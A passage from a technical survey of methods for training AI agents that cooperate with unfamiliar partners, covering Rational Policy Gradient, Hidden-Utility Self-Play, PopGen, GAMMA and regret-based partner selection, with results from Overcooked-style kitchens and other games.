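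An agent that has trained only with its manipulator might fail with the other agents just because they are unfamiliar. Each agent therefore also spends a small part of its training trying to score well with those agents. Lauffer and colleagues found that giving this practice a weight of 0.05 to 0.1 works best for finding different conventions, and 0.1 to 0.2 for making agents robust. A much larger weight removes the manipulator's influence.

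The method is slow because training two agents for diversity takes about twice as long as self-play, and adding the manipulators roughly triples that time. The gradients are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of games. There is no proof that training ends with rational policies.

### Coins and plate dispensers

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in STORM, a game in which two players collect red and green coins on a grid and earn a reward if they meet with the same colour. Their method produced two agents, one preferring each colour. When the two met, they collected different colours, then noticed the mismatch, and one switched to earn part of the reward. CoMeDi's agents drove the cross-play score to zero. In a second version, both players lost 0.1 points for every step that either spent in a particular corner. CoMeDi's agent learned to go there on purpose in cross-play,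 while the rational agents stayed away.

In Cramped Room, the three methods gave these scores in points:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

Recordings of the cross-play games show that scores were low because agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. A large gap in this kitchen can therefore come from sabotage, so the wide gap that Loo and colleagues reported there may not be a sign of diversity. The CoMeDi cooperator of Sarkar and colleagues could still do well with people in the same kitchen because it imitated only self-play games, in which nobody blocks the dispenser.

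Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little genuine diversity, but another of their experiments complicates this. They froze an ordinary self-play agent and used manipulators to train a rational partner to score as badly with it as possible. This partner walked anticlockwise around the kitchen, while the frozen agent followed a convention in which both cooks go clockwise. The two got in each other's way and scored 4.6 points instead of 240. An attacker trained without the rationality condition blocked the plate dispenser, and Lauffer and colleagues note on their project page that this reveals no meaningful weakness.

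So the kitchen has at least two clashing conventions. The rational population may have scored 240 in cross-play because its members learned to cope with both. That would make them good teammates but less useful training partners, because a cooperator could succeed with all of them without learning to adapt.

The same technique works with other objectives. In a version of STORM where players cannot see each other, Lauffer and colleagues trained agents in four ways, froze them, and attacked each with two kinds of rational partner. The first tried to minimise the agent's score. The second tried to maximise the agent's regret, by playing in ways that would let another agent do well but make this one do badly.

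| How the agent trained | Score in training | Against lowest-score attack | Against regret attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational diversity | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| With a rational lowest-score attacker | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a rational regret attacker | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The regret attack exposed a weakness in the self-play agent that the other attack did not. Training for diversity gave hardly any protection, perhaps because an agent that cannot see its partner cannot adapt. Without the rationality condition, the attacker collected no coins and every agent scored zero.

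Where agents could see each other, rational diversity did better. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents trained with two different bonuses for unpredictable actions could not work together at all, while the rational agents did almost perfectly with any partner in one of the two roles. The rational agents also scored much higher in cross-play than self-play agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. In simplified Hanabi, self-play with a large bonus was a strong competitor. All the partners in these tests were trained agents.

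### What the rationality condition lets through

The condition works well in the matrix game because D is worse than C against every partner. In longer games, it excludes much less. For example, a partner in the landmark game might pick a landmark at random each round. Every policy scores 2.5 points on average with this partner, so every policy is a best response to it, including one that runs away from everybody else. In Forced Coordination, every policy is likewise a best response to a partner that never passes anything across the counter.

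Policies that use handshakes also satisfy the definition. The saboteur that opens at east scores a perfect 10 with its own copy, so it is a best response to that copy. Its behavior after a failed handshake never affects this score, so the condition doesn't restrict that behavior. Even a handshake that loses 2 points is a best response to a teammate who refuses to cooperate without one.

Training leaves less room for sabotage than the definition does. A partner who plays at random gives an agent nothing to learn from, so a manipulator can't teach sabotage that way. Agents also explore, which takes them into situations that their finished policy would avoid. They spend part of training trying to score with the other agents, which directly rewards cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Lauffer and colleagues used this cooperative practice in STORM, Overcooked and Hanabi, so their results do not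 show how much the manipulators contribute on their own.

A policy can count as rational because it is the best response to a partner that is itself irrational. If the matrix game had a third row, with −1 under C, 0 under D and −1 under E, D would be the best response to that row and would pass the test. But the new row is worse than A in every column, so no sensible player would choose it. Applying the test twice would solve the problem, since the first pass would remove the new row and the second would remove D. Rational Policy Gradient applies the test only once and does not require the manipulators to be rational.

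Even a partner that passes a stricter test may follow a convention that no stranger uses, because the test doesn't measure how common a convention is. The method also tends to produce skilled partners, because each agent learns to do as well as it can with its manipulator. Like BRDiv, it leaves out the unskilled partners that made such a difference to fictitious co-play.

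## Partners with other aims: randomised rewards and described behaviours

All the partners described so far learn from the game's points, even when training also rewards them for being different. A person may also care about other things, and may play skilfully while avoiding carrying onions, favouring serving, or waiting for the other player to start. Each partner can therefore be given its own reward to maximise, which the cooperator cannot see and which may not match the task reward.

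Self-play doesn't reward agents for becoming such partners. Suppose a cook always stands still until a pot is full. Paired with a copy of itself, it scores nothing because both wait, and training removes the habit as soon as loading a pot earns points. If the cook trains with a separate teammate, waiting still wastes time it could spend fetching plates. Early checkpoints may also stand idle, but they do so because they lack skill, and they don't serve the soup efficiently once the pot is full.

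In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues designed a kitchen, Distant Tomato, that shows the problem. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, and a mixture is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time but takes much more walking, so onion soup is the better choice. Every fictitious co-play partner learned to cook only onions. The cooperator trained with them then put onions into pots where a new partner had begun a tomato soup.

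A method that minimises cross-play scores might find a pair of tomato cooks here, because pairing a tomato cook with an onion cook ruins the soup. But its objective would still not favour a cook who gives up points to avoid a job.

### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

The remedy of Yu and colleagues is Hidden-Utility Self-Play, or HSP. It gives each partner a hidden reward, a weighted sum of events in the game:

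$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is 1 if event $k$ happens when the players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ sets how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer lists events, such as picking up a dish, and a few possible weights for each. The program draws one weight per event at random.
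2. A partner learns to maximise the resulting reward, while a teammate learns beside it to maximise the task reward.
3. After doing this 36 times, the program discards the teammates and keeps the 18 partners that differ most in how often each event occurs in their games.
4. The designer adds 18 maximum-entropy partners, taken from three stages of six training runs, and trains the cooperator with all 36 to maximise the task reward.

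The teammate in step 2 makes one-sided preferences workable, because a partner rewarded only for serving needs another agent to fill the pots, and a copy of itself would not fill them.

For the kitchens that serve only onion soup, the designers allowed weights of −10, 0 or 10 for most events. The reward for a finished soup, 20 points, either counts in full or not at all. Take two of the possible draws:

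| Event | Partner A | Partner B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up an onion | −10 | 0 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10 | 10 |
| Picking up a dish | 0 | 0 |
| Taking soup from the pot | 10 | −10 |
| Delivering soup | 0 | −10 |
| Finished soup (20 points) | Counts | Counts |

If A loads three onions and its teammate serves, A's hidden reward for that soup is −30 − 30 + 20 = −40. If the teammate loads and A serves, it is 10 + 20 = 30. If A makes the soup alone, it gets −30. A's reward is therefore higher with no soup than when it handles onions, so it waits for a full pot. B gets 30 + 20 = 50 for loading and −10 − 10 + 20 = 0 for serving. Alone, B gets 30 per soup, so it will serve if nobody else does. A cooperator has to load when paired with A and serve when paired with B, although the task reward is the same in both games.

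There are 216 such combinations for these kitchens, and many lead to the same behaviour, so step 3 removes near duplicates. It takes the average number of times each event occurs with each partner, divides it by the highest average for any partner, and adds up the differences between two partners. A and B are far apart by this measure. Two cooks who do the same jobs by different routes have a distance of zero, so the measure avoids the main objection to statistical diversity. But it also ignores whether a cook goes round Coordination Ring clockwise or anticlockwise, which is the difference that matters most in that kitchen.

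Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward that makes it optimal. That guarantee is weak, because the reward can be chosen to favour whatever the person already does. It also doesn't cover the weighted sums that the method uses, or people who adjust to their partner as they play.

### Tests with proxies and people

HSP gained little when paired with human proxies. It scored highest in Asymmetric Advantages, with 300 and 217 points in the two starting positions, against 292 and 203 for a maximum-entropy cooperator. The two scored about the same in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. But the proxies are a narrow test, because Yu and colleagues found that they covered only part of the range of ways people divide the cooking and serving.

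The gain was much larger with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. In Distant Tomato, the HSP cooperator scored 278 points with this partner, while three cooperators trained with other methods scored between 16 and 23.

Leaving out step 3 lowered the score in Coordination Ring from about 160 to 139, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the duplicates. But a population of only the 36 unfiltered partners, with no maximum-entropy agents, scored 158 there, so duplicates alone can't explain the drop.

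Sixty volunteers then played, twelve in each of five kitchens. They first tried four agents freely and ranked them by helpfulness. HSP ranked first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where the maximum-entropy agent ranked slightly higher. After that, they played 24 games with instructions to score as high as possible. The table averages the scores over both starting positions.

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory Diversity | HSP |
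| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, all four agents scored about the same. HSP scored clearly higher than the others in Counter Circuit and in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and three recipes. It had the lowest average in Distant Tomato, the kitchen designed to show its strength, although scores there varied so much that the differences mean little. People who want a high score have good reason to cook onions, and when they do, a partner who can help with tomatoes has no advantage.

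In that kitchen, only the HSP agent correctly added tomatoes to pots that already held some, at a rate of 1.4 per game. All the cooperators had received bonus points in training for helping to complete a tomato soup, but only HSP's population was built to include partners who would start one. So the free-play rankings fit the idea of hidden aims better than the scores do, because a partner can help people play the way they like without raising the score.

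Other methods have since used event-based partners to generate training data. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) recorded games between such partners and their best responses, then trained a network on the recordings to pick suitable actions after seeing a new partner's recent games. The network adapts over several episodes without further training, which relaxes the requirement to cooperate well from the first episode.

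A partner can also describe its aim. In *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) combine this description with evidence from the partner's actions. In Overcooked, their agent averaged 43.9 points without a description, 45.4 with a vague one and 49.2 with a precise one.

### Where the random rewards came from

HSP adapts an idea from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which used it for a different purpose, to find good solutions that ordinary training almost never reaches.

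Their basic example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4 points, and if both choose hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter loses 10. When the other hunter chooses stag with probability $p$, stag is the better choice only if

$$4p-10(1-p)>3p+(1-p),$$

which means $p > 11/12$. Suppose training starts each hunter at a random probability. Unless at least one of them starts above 11/12, both drift towards hare. The chance of that condition being met is 1 − (11/12)² ≈ 16%, so at least 84% of runs miss the better solution.

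Tang and colleagues instead draw the four payoffs at random, train on the altered game, and test the trained hunters in the original one. They prove that at least 40% of such runs find the stag solution, however large the original penalty is. With ten runs, the chance of finding it at least once is above 99%, compared with at most 82% for ten runs of ordinary training. For larger games, they randomise the weights on the listed events, as HSP does.

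Tang and colleagues train both hunters under altered payoffs, then select whichever result does best in the original game and train it further. HSP alters only one player's reward and keeps the result even if it plays the original game badly.

They also trained agents to adapt to the varied strategies they had found. In Monster-Hunt, players can eat apples alone or catch a monster together, but a player who meets the monster alone loses points. They tested the adaptive agent with partners it had not met in training. With one that tried to hunt with it, the agent took part in 20.9 joint catches per game. With one that only ate apples, it took part in 2.7 and mostly ate apples too.

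Random weights can also produce behaviour that few designers would think to write down. In a version of Agar.io, a game where cells grow by eating smaller cells, a fully shared reward led the smaller player to wait in a corner until its partner ate it.

### PopGen: from a description to a program

A language model can propose the partners instead. In *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a model describe a new behaviour in words and translate it into a reward function, which they used to train a partner. In PopGen (Teiletche and colleagues, October 2026), the model writes the partner's program directly.

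In the first stage, the model reads a description of the game, proposes about twice as many behaviours as needed, and estimates how probable each one is. Asking for probabilities encourages the model to include less common answers. In response to a second request, the model merges the proposals into the best set. In Overcooked, for example, one behaviour might be to specialise in bringing onions to the pot.

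Teiletche and colleagues measure the variety of a set by its semantic diversity. An embedding model turns each description into a vector $e_k$ of length 1, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For $K$ descriptions, the measure is the average distance between pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k^{\top}e_\ell)}$$

A score based only on variety would reward nonsense, so another model gives each description separate grades from 0 to 5 for relevance, realism and specificity. In sets of 30 behaviours, PopGen reached a diversity of 0.73 and a quality of 12.7 out of 15. Descriptions requested independently scored higher on quality, at 14.5, but were much less diverse, at 0.45.

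The second stage turns each description into a Python function that chooses the partner's actions. The program plays several test games with a fixed teammate, and a model that reads images and text judges whether each game shows the described behaviour. If too few do, another model diagnoses the fault and the code is rewritten, for up to five attempts. In starting situations not used for these corrections, the share of games that matched the description rose from 57% to 66%.

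### Four games and sixteen strangers

Teiletche and colleagues trained cooperators with four PopGen partners and compared them with cooperators from four other methods. They used four games, including landmarks and foraging, which appeared above. In the third, predator–prey, a player can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points or a stag with its partner for 2. The fourth is Overcooked, played in one large room with points for each subtask. Each game had four scripted test partners, written without a language model. The first table gives average scores, with the standard deviation over five runs.

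| Training population | Landmarks | Foraging | Predator–prey | Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play seeds | 1.01 ± 0.25 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 1.21 ± 0.12 | 63 ± 65 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.93 ± 0.31 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.09 | 41 ± 52 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.45 ± 0.46 | 0.72 ± 0.14 | 1.30 ± 0.17 | 34 ± 38 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 86 ± 31 |
| PopGen | 1.70 ± 0.56 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 1.59 ± 0.08 | 121 ± 59 |

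The second takes only the lowest-scoring partner from each run:

| Training population | Landmarks | Foraging | Predator–prey | Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play seeds | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0 ± 0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0 ± 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2 ± 4 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11 ± 1 |
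| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31 ± 45 |

PopGen has the highest mean in every environment, but its lead is convincing only in predator–prey. In foraging, the lead is clear on average but not in the worst case. In the landmark game, CoMeDi does about as well as PopGen with the worst partner and varies less between runs.

The Overcooked average depends heavily on one test partner, which loads the pot and starts it but never serves. PopGen's cooperator scored 341 with this partner, and 36, 53 and 53 with the other three. CoMeDi's scored 81 with it, and 11, 141 and 112 with the others. Without that partner, CoMeDi would have the higher average, at 88 to PopGen's 47.

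PopGen's cooperator changes its job to suit its partner. It delivered 8.1 soups per episode with the partner that loads and starts the pot. With a partner that serves, it delivered none and loaded 5.2 onions instead. It is much better at delivering soups than at loading onions.

Another experiment in Overcooked varied the number of distinct behaviours from one to eight, copying partners so that every population had eight members. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed with at least one test partner. Worst-case scores rose sharply from three behaviours onwards, and adding a fourth raised the average score by 34%. Beyond four, both semantic diversity and average scores levelled off. Overcooked has only a few jobs to divide, and the four test partners differ mainly in which jobs they do, so four behaviours may be enough for this test but too few for a game with more roles.

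Teiletche and colleagues also had a model write reward functions from the same descriptions, as in Li and colleagues' method, and trained partners on them. Cooperators trained with the program partners scored higher in all four games than those trained with the reward-trained partners. On average, the programs matched their descriptions in 66% of games and the reward-trained partners in 43%. The gap was widest in foraging, at 61% to 13%, and almost absent in predator–prey, at 74% to 71%. Writing a program took 8 seconds, while training a partner on a reward took 48 minutes.

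An agent can often collect a reward without behaving as its designer intended, which explains the mismatch. This is less of a problem for HSP, whose random weights have no intended behaviour to match. Teiletche and colleagues did not include HSP in their comparison, so their results don't show whether descriptions work better than random weights.

### Who decides what a partner can want

HSP needs somebody who knows the game to choose the events and their weights, which Yu and colleagues name as a limitation. These choices can matter a lot. In Distant Tomato, the weight for picking up a tomato could only be 0, 10 or 20, so no draw directly penalised a partner for fetching one. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) narrows the choice further, using twelve partners from three hand-picked groups that prefer logistics, cooking or sourcing ingredients.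 Every partner also keeps the task reward.

The events don't have to cover every skill the cooperator will need. No event used in the onion kitchens is for passing an onion over a counter, yet HSP's cooperator did this with people in Counter Circuit more often than the other agents did. A partner rewarded for picking up onions and penalised for putting them in pots may leave them on counters, where the cooperator can learn to collect them. People in Coordination Ring also reported that only the HSP agent made way when the two players blocked each other, although no event records the direction of travel.

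PopGen leaves much of the choice of behaviours to a language model, whose idea of a plausible player may be wrong. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents run by language models rely heavily on the meaning of the words that describe a game. In one test they scored as well as people and used the same strategies, but they sometimes failed in ways that people rarely would. In PopGen, one family of models writes the behaviours, grades their realism and checks the programs, so a mistaken idea of how people play could pass every check.

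Semantic diversity can also miss the differences that matter for cooperation. In the landmark game, partners described as "always goes north" and "always goes west" require different responses, even though the descriptions are nearly identical. The descriptions "hurries north" and "wanders north, admiring the view" differ more in wording, but the two partners require almost the same response. Designers must also still decide how partners should vary, even when the prompts are found automatically. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) automatically searches for prompts that make language models act as varied teammates, but the designer has to specify the measures of variation.

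Described partners have the advantage that a person can inspect them. Anyone who reads four descriptions can notice that nobody serves the soup, add a cook who does, and correct the program if that cook misbehaves. Teiletche and colleagues had to count actions in finished games to find the same gap in the self-play agents that spent nearly all their time on onions. But readers can only notice omissions they think to look for. The test partners were also programs with equally recognisable roles, and Teiletche and colleagues say a study with people is still needed.

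## Sampling new partners from a learned generative model

Seeds, incompatible conventions, random rewards and written programs all produce a finite list of partners. A designer can treat this list as a sample from a larger space of possible partners and train a generative model on it. The model is a network that produces new partners resembling those on the list. Some would fall between the listed partners, such as a cook who is faster than one and slower than another. It is less clear whether the model can produce partners outside the range the list covers.

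The idea is older than its use for training cooperators. *Behavioural Repertoire via Generative Adversarial Policy Networks* (2018) proposed a model that generates controllers for a task, so that a designer could draw as many as needed instead of storing a library. Derek and Isola (2021), in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, put a whole population into one network, where a short list of numbers selects the policy. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, turned a generative model into a source of training partners. Their method, GAMMA, has four steps:

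1. The designer takes a population built by some other method, lets its members play with one another, and records the games.
2. Two networks learn from the recordings. The encoder reads a partner's whole game and compresses it into a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$. The decoder receives this vector and the game so far, and gives a probability for each action the partner might take next.
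3. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random vector. The decoder then plays the partner for the whole episode, with that vector held fixed.
4. The cooperator learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to score well with these partners.

As an example of the scale, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, recorded three games for each of the 576 ordered pairings of 24 maximum-entropy agents, and used vectors of 16 numbers, for a model that builds on GAMMA.

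### What the autoencoder learns

The two networks together form a variational autoencoder. Its encoder doesn't assign a single vector to a game $\tau$. It gives a mean and a spread for each number, which define a bell-shaped distribution $q(z\mid\tau)$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \ln p(a_t\mid z,h_t)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

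where $h_t$ is the game up to step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the partner took. The first term is high when the decoder, given the vector, predicts the recorded actions well. The second is a penalty for vectors that stray from the standard normal distribution $\mathcal N(0,I)$, in which each number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty is necessary because step 3 draws its vectors from that distribution, and they should land where the decoder has had practice.

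The weight $\beta$ sets how much the divergence counts against the first term. In the landmark game, a decoder that sees the earlier rounds can predict every move of a fixed partner except the first, so a vector that identifies the partner raises the first term by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per game. Suppose the encoder uses two numbers and places the four partners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each number. The divergence is then about 2.5. At $\beta = 1$ this penalty exceeds the gain, and the model does better by ignoring the vector. At $\beta = 0.1$, the highest value that Yang and colleagues use, the penalty is only 0.25. A model that ignored the vector could still produce all four partners here by choosing a first landmark at random and staying there, but the designer could not control which partner it produced.

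### Steering the draws with human games

A designer can use a few recorded human games to choose which vectors the agent should practice with more. In the human-adaptive version of GAMMA, the encoder turns these games into vectors, and the program draws new vectors from the region around them instead of from the whole standard normal distribution.

Suppose one of the numbers reflects how often a cook passes onions across the counter, and the human games centre on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary draws exceed 1 in 16% of cases, while the shifted draws exceed it in 84%. The cooperator now practises mostly with partners who often pass onions, although neither network has changed. Shifting the draws needs little data because the human games are only used to locate people in the space, whereas behaviour cloning has to learn the whole game from them.

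Changing how the latent variables are sampled can't produce behaviour that the decoder is unable to generate. *FlowDAgger* (2026) describes the same limit in robotics, where human corrections steer a frozen generative policy through its latent variables. If the desired behaviour lies far outside what the policy can produce, the method recovers only the closest behaviour it can. Further training on the human games can change the decoder. Liang and colleagues compared adjusting only the decoder with adjusting the whole model.

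### Results with people and with fixed partners

Eighty people played with Liang and colleagues' agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and the new Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can choose between onions and tomatoes. The team built versions of GAMMA on fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy and CoMeDi populations, and compared them with cooperators trained directly on those populations. They compared the versions that used human data with an agent trained with models that imitate humans.

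Liang and colleagues report that the generative model improved scores with both artificial and human data, but two of the comparisons were not statistically significant. One compared the maximum-entropy cooperators with and without the model in Counter Circuit, and the other compared the human-adaptive version with the agent trained with imitated humans in Multi-Strategy Counter. Counter Circuit may leave little room for improvement. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), a later study with 40 people, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues found no significant difference in Counter Circuit between GAMMA and their extension of it, and they suspect that both play close to the optimum.

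Other teams have since tested GAMMA with trained partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and timed orders. The table compares a cooperator trained directly on each population with a GAMMA cooperator trained on a generative model of that population. The third population had 24 partners with event-based rewards similar to HSP's, and the 12 held-out partners were of the same kind.

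| Layout | Fictitious co-play: direct | GAMMA | Maximum entropy: direct | GAMMA | Event-based rewards: direct | GAMMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 427 | 617 | 437 | 682 | 470 | 574 |
| Hallway | 366 | 538 | 440 | 575 | 454 | 513 |
| Forced Coordination | 56 | 38 | 50 | 32 | 79 | 48 |
| Ring | 289 | 395 | 336 | 369 | 640 | 388 |

The model helped the fictitious co-play population most, with clear gains in three kitchens. With the event-based partners, it produced two gains within the noise and two losses larger than the noise. Those partners already resembled the test partners, so an imperfect imitation of them may have made the training worse.

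In Forced Coordination, GAMMA scored lower with all three populations. The paper attributes this to many generated partners playing badly. Neither cook can do the whole job alone in this kitchen, so a cooperator paired with a bad partner earns almost no reward to learn from.

Wang and colleagues also retrained GAMMA to compare it with CooT, their network that adapts from recorded games. Their test partners had fixed preferences, and the games were half the usual length. In the first episode in Coordination Ring, GAMMA scored 29.8 and CooT scored 29.6. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA scored 9.6, less than half the value of one soup, and CooT scored 21.3. Wang and colleagues point out that these partners could not adapt to the cooperator, while people in the original study could. Those people may have hidden some of GAMMA's weaknesses by working around them.

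### The missing tomatoes

In the Multi-Strategy Counter kitchen, the CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes. The generative model trained on its games didn't learn to use them either, so the cooperator trained with that model got no practice with tomato cooks, although the people it would meet could choose to use tomatoes.

This happens because training raises the decoder's probability for each recorded action at the expense of all the others. If every recorded cook walks past the tomatoes, the decoder learns to give picking one up a probability close to zero, whatever the vector. The recordings also don't show what a cook does next with a tomato in hand, so even if the decoder happened to pick one up, it would have no training for what follows. Drawing more vectors doesn't help, because they all go through the same decoder. For the same reason, training a model on partners that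 go north, east and south doesn't teach it to produce one that goes west.

Still, a model can produce partners that nobody recorded. Suppose a population contains a north-goer that never slips and an east-goer that slips in three rounds out of ten. If one number in the vector represents the landmark and another represents reliability, the decoder can also produce a north-goer that slips and an east-goer that doesn't. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute GAMMA's success to this ability to interpolate between recorded strategies or combine them. The 2018 proposal for generated controllers had likewise argued that a flexible enough model could go beyond simple interpolation.

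A generative model can add variety by recombining habits, but the habits have to come from the population it was trained on. If no agent in that population cooks tomatoes, the model could produce many kinds of onion cook and no tomato cook. The starting population therefore matters at least as much as it would without the model, and a designer may find a missing habit harder to notice among thousands of different vectors than in a list of eight agents.

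### Coherent partners and blends

Filling a gap between known partners is useful only if a sensible partner could exist there. A cook of medium speed fits between a fast cook and a slow one, but the only cook between one who goes round Coordination Ring clockwise and one who goes anticlockwise may be one who keeps turning back. Distance in the latent space is a poor guide to whether a gap can be filled sensibly because, as Teiletche and colleagues object, it may not match the differences in strategy that people recognise.

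Random draws can often land in such gaps. With the four partners placed as above, only about a third of vectors drawn from the standard normal distribution fall within two standard deviations of a partner in both numbers. For the rest, the decoder has few or no nearby recorded games from which to learn what the vector means.

Suppose a vector lies halfway between the north-goer and the east-goer, and the decoder gives each landmark a probability of one half. If the decoder's input leaves out earlier rounds, the partner picks a landmark at random every round, and no cooperator can average more than 5 points. If the input includes earlier rounds, only the first choice is random. Every recorded partner that opened at north stayed there, so after one move north the decoder predicts north again, and the partner behaves like an ordinary north-goer. GAMMA's decoder does take the game so far as input,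 which should make incoherent blends less common. In a kitchen, however, the first few steps may fit several recorded partners, so a generated cook could still change its plan halfway.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* introduced TALENTS, a method that draws from fewer of these gaps. It sorts the vectors of recorded games into clusters and draws each training partner from around the centre of one. The cooperator is told the partner's cluster during training but has to infer it when playing with a stranger. At every step, it checks how well each cluster would have predicted the partner's last action and shifts weight to the better predictors. It then mixes in a small equal share for every cluster so that no cluster's weight drops to zero.

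That last step matters when a partner changes its habits. If two clusters give the observed action probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, simple reweighting favours the first by about a million to one after ten such actions. It then takes ten actions with the probabilities reversed to bring the clusters level. If 5% of the total weight is split equally between the clusters at each step, the second overtakes after three of those reversed actions. When an experiment swapped the partner halfway through the game, a version of TALENTS without this sharing failed to update and scored less in the second half.

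TALENTS scored higher on average than GAMMA in 11 of the 12 combinations of population and kitchen. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with a cooperator trained directly on a population (p < 0.05 for both). But TALENTS changes both the partners and what the cooperator knows about them, so these results don't show that clustering made the partners more coherent.

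A generative model can also produce partners that behave coherently but don't help. Chaudhary and colleagues froze a GAMMA model and searched its vectors for the partners with whom their cooperator scored worst. The search mostly stayed in one region, where it found a partner that stood still in a corner. They argue that a frozen model trained on cooperative games cannot learn to sabotage, but this depends on the games it was trained on. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi's agents blocked the plate dispenser when paired with one another, and a model trained on such games would learn to imitate the blocking.

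### Partners out of sight

Yang and colleagues studied a cooking game in which each cook sees only a small area around itself. Different partners then look alike for much of the game, and the encoder gives them overlapping vectors. With a view of seven by seven tiles, GAMMA scored 163 in the Open layout, compared with 142 for fictitious co-play and 116 for maximum entropy. It had no clear advantage over either method in the other three layouts.

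PIP trains two encoders. The first sees everything that either player can see. The second sees only one player's view and learns to produce a vector similar to the first encoder's for each game. The cooperator also gets networks that estimate where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. In Open, the two encoders alone raised the score from 163 to 182, and the estimates alone raised it to 183. With standard errors of about 10, neither gain is clear. Using both raised it to 249, so the improved partners seem to have helped much more when the cooperator could track them. In a study with 66 people, teams scored highest with PIP, and players ranked it first more often than GAMMA or Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

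The limited view doesn't fully explain GAMMA's weakness. When Yang and colleagues trained GAMMA with a full view and tested it in Open with the same partners, it scored 143, no better than the version with a limited view. They suggest that partners with a limited view sometimes search or wait, which a cooperator trained only with fully sighted partners has never encountered.

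## Choosing partners while training goes on: regret and open-ended curricula

A partner that differs from every other member of a population can still teach the cooperator nothing if the cooperator already plays well with it. Methods that fix the population before training cannot account for this. A designer can instead create or select partners during training, looking for those with whom the current cooperator scores lower than it could.

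This shortfall is the cooperative regret. For a cooperator $c$ and a partner $p$ it is

$$R(c,p)=\max_a J(a,p)-J(c,p)$$

The first term is the score that $p$ reaches with its best response. Three invented partners, in a game worth up to 10 points, show how regret differs from a low score:

| Partner | Best possible score | Score with the cooperator now | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never does anything useful, whoever it plays with | 0 | 0 | 0 |
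| Follows an unfamiliar convention | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Cooperates only after a secret handshake | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A search for the lowest score passes over the unfamiliar convention, the only one of the three clearly worth practising with. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that such a search can settle on partners with whom every policy gets the worst possible score, so the cooperator learns nothing. The rank-based sampling of Zhao and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. Choosing partners by regret rules out the useless partner, but it requires training a best response to every candidate and ranks the saboteur highest.

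Regret can favour a bad partner even without a handshake. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, give an example with one move, in which the cooperator picks a row and the partner picks a column:

| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

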